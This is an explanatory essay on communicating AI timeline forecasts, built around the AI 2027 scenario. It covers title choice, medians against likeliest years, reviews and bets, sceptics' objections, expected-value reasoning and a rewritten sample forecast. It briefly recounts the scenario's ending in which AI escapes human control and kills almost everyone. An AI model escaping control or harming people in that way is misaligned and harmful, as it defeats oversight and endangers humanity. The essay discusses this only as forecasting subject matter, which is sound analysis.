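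A model can also look more precise than it is. Lifland told AXRP that changing the assumption behind the steep curve can move his forecast a lot. His 20th percentile for automated coding was about the end of 2027, and his 75th was in the late 2030s or around 2040.

Stories are the easiest form to read and remember. Lifland and his co-authors wrote one because people who warned about AI rarely worked out how events would unfold, and because a concrete story gives critics something to object to. They also learned from writing it, because they tried to write a hopeful ending in which humanity had plenty of time to make AI safe and couldn't find one that seemed politically realistic. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo describes the method as guessing the near future, treating that guess as settled, and then guessing the following year. He admits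 that this means making many things up.

Vivid details can make readers overestimate a story's probability, and it is also hard for writers to decide how many surprises to include. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always chooses the most likely next month will leave out every such event, even though the chance of three years passing without one is only 0.97³⁶, or 33%.

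### The year in the title

In *AI 2027*, AI systems automate coding in early 2027 and become superintelligent by December. In the ending its authors thought more likely, companies and governments keep racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the leading company slows down and humans survive.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a blog post about reactions to the scenario, reported almost a million visitors to the scenario's website within a few weeks. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* quotes the American vice-president, JD Vance, as saying that he had read the scenario. A critic in the same discussion complained that people mostly took it as a warning about competition with China, when its authors' main worry was that AI would escape human control.

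The title caused a different misunderstanding. When the authors began the project in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely single year and changing the story would have taken a lot of work. Alexander, who had rewritten the text to make it more engaging, subtitled his announcement on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

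A forecast's most likely year can be well before its median year because there are several possible delays, each unlikely on its own. The project's example is a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A story made of likely events would leave out all three. But if they are independent, there is a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) that at least one will happen.

Few readers noticed the difference between a forecast's likeliest year and its median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists newspapers, including the Guardian, that implied the forecasters had been confident of 2027. Some then compared 2027 with dates from the project's newer model and reported a long delay. But 2027 was the likeliest year, while the newer dates were based on median assumptions, and those were Lifland's rather than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's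 median for AGI had in fact moved from 2028 to late 2030.

The authors reply that they stressed their uncertainty several times, and they have since added a paragraph about it to the foreword. A commenter under *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* praised them for being about as open as possible with people who constantly oversimplify what they say. Other defenders complain that readers ignore caveats no matter how many there are. A critic answered that the title "AI 2027–2047" would have made the uncertainty harder to ignore.

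A forecast's most important caveat has to be in its title, because many people who talk about the forecast know only the title. Yudkowsky, who shares the AI 2027 team's fears, thought their title traded their credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. Kokotajlo said he would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had told him so in time. He had ranked "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third in a survey of the team, and in hindsight he thought it was the only one of his top three that would have been better.

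Putting a year in the title may have attracted more readers, but it also carried a large risk. Lifland regretted that people had fixated on the year, though he thought many had rightly come to believe that AGI could arrive soon. In the AXRP interview, he said that Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. That left about an 80% chance that the year would pass without AGI, which Ord expects many people to treat as a failed prediction. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated in August that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, but a headline at the end of 2027 is unlikely to mention this.

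### Giving readers something to check

Readers who can't judge the argument can still judge how the forecaster behaves. *AI 2027* sets a better example in this respect than in its choice of title. Its authors named dozens of people who had read drafts, including critics such as Gary Marcus, and paid an outside group, FutureSearch, for independent forecasts.

A list of reviewers shows that critics had a chance to object, but not what they said or whether the authors listened. Forecasters can solve this by publishing the reviews, as Karnofsky's colleagues did with several of their reports.

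She can also pay people to find mistakes. The project offered $100 for an error and at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast. It also invited bets, and Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI wouldn't reach the scenario's standard for superhuman coding by the end of 2028. The authors soon found that most of the bets on offer depended on whether AI would rapidly improve itself in 2027 or 2028, so winning ten of them would be little better evidence than winning one.

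Near-term predictions need a clear test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for predicting a date at all, but puts the chance of powerful AI by then at around 6%. Redwood would have preferred a more precise prediction, along with others that fell due earlier. Without earlier predictions, readers have nothing to check until the deadline.

When a forecast turns out wrong, the forecaster should say so and leave the old number where people can find it. Lifland and Kokotajlo have published their medians for AGI as far back as they can trace them. In 2018 Kokotajlo's median was 2070. By the end of 2020 it was 2030, and it later moved to 2027, then back to the end of 2030 by January 2026. This record shows that he revises his forecast in both directions, as the AI Futures Project pointed out when it brought its dates forward again in its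 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Opponents can still quote the record as proof that he is guessing.

Forecasters should disclose their interests on the same page. The project discloses on its website that its chief operating officer also helps to manage an AI venture fund. Readers can't tell from this whether the fund influenced the forecast, but they would have more reason to suspect that it did if they had learned about the officer's role from a journalist.

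#### Does a trusted messenger help?

A forecaster may be the wrong person to deliver her own forecast. The best evidence on this comes from other subjects. In 2018 Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs reported an experiment in which Americans read corrections of false claims about climate change. Corrections from Republicans speaking against their party's usual position worked best. In 2021 Matthew Goldberg and colleagues reported on a month of online video advertisements in two congressional districts, featuring speakers whom conservatives were likely to trust. Republicans there became several percentage points more likely to accept that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful.

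These effects are useful but small, and the speakers had a scientific consensus behind them. The evidence on AI is thinner. The researchers Field surveyed preferred the text by Stuart Russell, a fellow researcher, but it didn't clearly change their views more than the other texts did. The sceptics who said they would follow other superforecasters haven't yet had to do so.

A forecaster can also mislead readers by her choice of messenger. Suppose she shows a bad argument to ten respected economists, each with an independent 10% chance of endorsing it by mistake. The chance that at least one endorses it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If she then publicises an endorsement, she should say how many economists she asked.

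### Stating the sceptic's case

Some people will reject the forecast whoever presents it, but the forecaster still has to describe their view. A good test is whether they would accept the description as their own. Steve Newman objected to *AI 2027* that research consists of many kinds of work, and speeding up most of them doesn't help much if one stays slow. For example, if 5% of the work stays at human speed, the whole can't go more than 20 times faster, however fast the other 95% becomes. It would be careless to summarise this objection as doubt that AI will speed up research.

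Stating the objection this way makes it clear what a good reply has to do. The project endorsed an answer by Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AI is better than the best researchers at everything they do, no part of their work has to stay at human speed. He added that a shortage of computing power could still be a serious bottleneck, and that this was the question to argue about. The two sides still disagreed, but the doubt, vague at first, was now specifically about computing power.

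Sceptics can do the same for forecasters. Anton Leicht argued that AI progress would slow as companies shifted to serving customers and the public turned against them. He also predicted how the project would respond. The project agreed that he had described its response correctly, so both sides could go straight to his answer.

#### Is it denialism?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, has compared scepticism about AI risk to climate change denial and called it "denialism". The comparison has some basis, because companies have paid to spread doubt about the dangers of their products before, and AI companies have a great deal of money at stake. People also keep raising some objections long after somebody has answered them. Field makes a milder comparison, noting that climate scepticism delayed government action and that scepticism about AI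 safety could be catastrophic, but also that undue alarm could do damage.

Calling readers "deniers" assumes the point in dispute. People who deny climate change reject a conclusion that nearly all climate scientists have drawn from decades of measurements, and nothing comparable exists for AI. In Field's survey, 43% of the participants agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the participants must have agreed with both statements, and "denier" is a poor description of them.

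The label "denier" fits timeline forecasts even worse. If rejecting the majority of experts made someone a denier, Kokotajlo would be one, because he forecasts transformative AI much sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert does.

The word might be fair for someone who rejects a specific finding after seeing good evidence for it, for example by insisting that AI has never reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. Even then, the forecaster will do better to name the finding, because the reader can then look it up. For everyone else, "sceptic" is accurate and not insulting.

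### Acting without agreement

Two people can disagree about a forecast and still agree about what to do. A precaution is worth its cost if

probability × harm prevented > cost

In this invented example, a minister has two advisers. One puts the chance of transformative AI by 2035 at 2%, and the other puts it at 20%. They agree on the following figures for what each measure would cost and how much harm it would prevent if transformative AI arrived by then.

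| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented | Expected benefit at 2% | Expected benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public laboratory that tests new AI systems | $10 million | $1 billion | $20 million | $200 million |
| Retraining for office workers | $500 million | $5 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| A ban on new data centres | $50 billion | $100 billion | $2 billion | $20 billion |

Both advisers should support the laboratory, which is worth its cost at any probability above 1%, and oppose the ban, which is worth its cost only above 50%. Only the decision on the retraining programme, where the threshold is 10%, depends on which adviser is right, so they can discuss that instead of AI in general. They might agree to design the programme now and start it if an agreed piece of evidence raises the sceptic's estimate above 10%.

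Measures with benefits unrelated to AI are easier to agree on. If better protection for the electricity grid costs $200 million but will prevent $190 million in damage from ordinary cyberattacks, the AI forecast has to justify only the remaining $10 million.

The calculation is only as reliable as its estimate of harm. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord points out that even a 1% chance of human extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. By the same arithmetic, a chance of one in 100,000 means 80,000 expected deaths, so a large enough harm can make almost any probability look decisive. A sceptic can reasonably ask how likely AI is to cause that harm if it comes, how much of the harm the measure would prevent, and whether the measure could backfire. Ord lists ways a ban on superintelligence might backfire, for instance by leaving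 many companies just below the limit and ready to race once the ban ended.

Ord criticizes people who treat uncertainty as permission to carry on as usual. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and plans as if it won't because it might not. A forecaster who plans only for the year she thinks most likely makes a similar mistake. A five-year project might lose half its expected value because AI could arrive first, but if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one, it would still do five times as much in expectation. Ord therefore wants different people to prepare for different dates.

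### When to stop, and when to doubt oneself

The forecaster can stop arguing once the sceptic has correctly stated her argument and named the step he doubts, if neither of them has new evidence about that step. She can also stop if they already agree on what to do, or if he says nothing would change his mind. Repeating the argument is unlikely to help, and she could spend the time on someone who hasn't heard it. She should resume the discussion when something happens that they had both agreed would matter.

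Before moving on from a reader who rejects her forecast, a forecaster should ask whether the rejection is evidence against it. Suppose the reader is an economist who accepts 60% of the forecasts that turn out right and 20% of those that turn out wrong. He rejects 40% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, so he is half as likely to reject a forecast if it is right. A forecaster who was 50% confident should therefore drop to 33%. If a second economist with the same record rejects the forecast for independent reasons, she should drop to 20%.

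A reader's refusal to be persuaded is evidence against a forecast only if the reader is competent, has examined the forecast and sometimes accepts others like it. If the forecaster has already allowed for disagreement from many economists, she shouldn't lower her estimate again each time she meets an economist who disagrees.

A critic's reasons for rejecting a forecast are better evidence than the rejection itself. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to his model. He credits Johnson and a blogger called titotal with pointing out real problems in it, although he thought titotal was too dismissive of such models in general. If a critic finds a mistake, the forecaster should correct her estimate, even if the critic would reject any forecast she made.

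When competent people keep disagreeing and nobody can find the mistake, Ord recommends a wider distribution. He argues that a narrow one gives too little weight to the chance that someone equally well informed is closer to the truth. If a forecaster gives transformative AI by 2035 a 60% chance and an equally good judge gives it 20%, averaging the two gives 40%. She may give her own estimate more weight if she has found a specific error in his reasoning, but not merely because it is hers. The same applies to sceptics, so someone who gives 2% but respects the judgment of people who give 20% should probably raise their estimate.

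### Rewriting an overconfident forecast

Here is an invented forecast of a familiar kind:

> AGI is coming in 2030, and it will change everything. AI's abilities double every few months, and exponential growth always surprises people. Everyone who works on this knows it. The deniers also said computers would never play chess. Unless governments act now, it will be too late.

The writer doesn't define AGI or say what is doubling. She gives one year with no probability and mixes a date with a claim about impact. "Everyone" is false, and "deniers" will lose her the readers she most needs. She asks governments to act without saying what they should do. Suppose we ask her what she really believes, and it turns out that 2030 is only her likeliest year. She could then write:

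> I think there is a 25% chance that by the end of 2030 an AI system will be able to replace all the human researchers at a leading AI company, and a 50% chance by the end of 2035. I think there is a 15% chance that this happens after 2060 or never. My main evidence is METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. Those tasks are easier to check than most research, and I am guessing how much that matters. If it matters more than I think, my 50% date should be about 2045. This forecast covers only what AI will be able to do, not how much it would change the economy or how dangerous it would be. The best argument against my forecast is that research takes judgement, which nobody can score automatically, so AI may learn it slowly. A colleague who holds this view, and who gives a 3% chance by 2030, has approved that sentence. I think there is a 40% chance that by the end of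 2027 an AI system will complete a month-long research project without help, and that outside reviewers will find it as good as a professional's. I will raise my estimate for 2030 from 25% to 40% if that happens, and lower it to 15% if it doesn't. I own shares in an AI company. My colleague and I both want the government to pay for independent tests of new AI systems, which we think are worth the money even if the chance by 2030 is only 3%.

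The figures in the fifth paragraph are consistent, because 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 15% is 25%. The new version is several times as long as the old one, and no newspaper will print all of it, so she should also write the sentence she wants people to quote: "There is about a one in four chance by 2030, and an even chance by 2035, that AI will be able to replace the people who build it."
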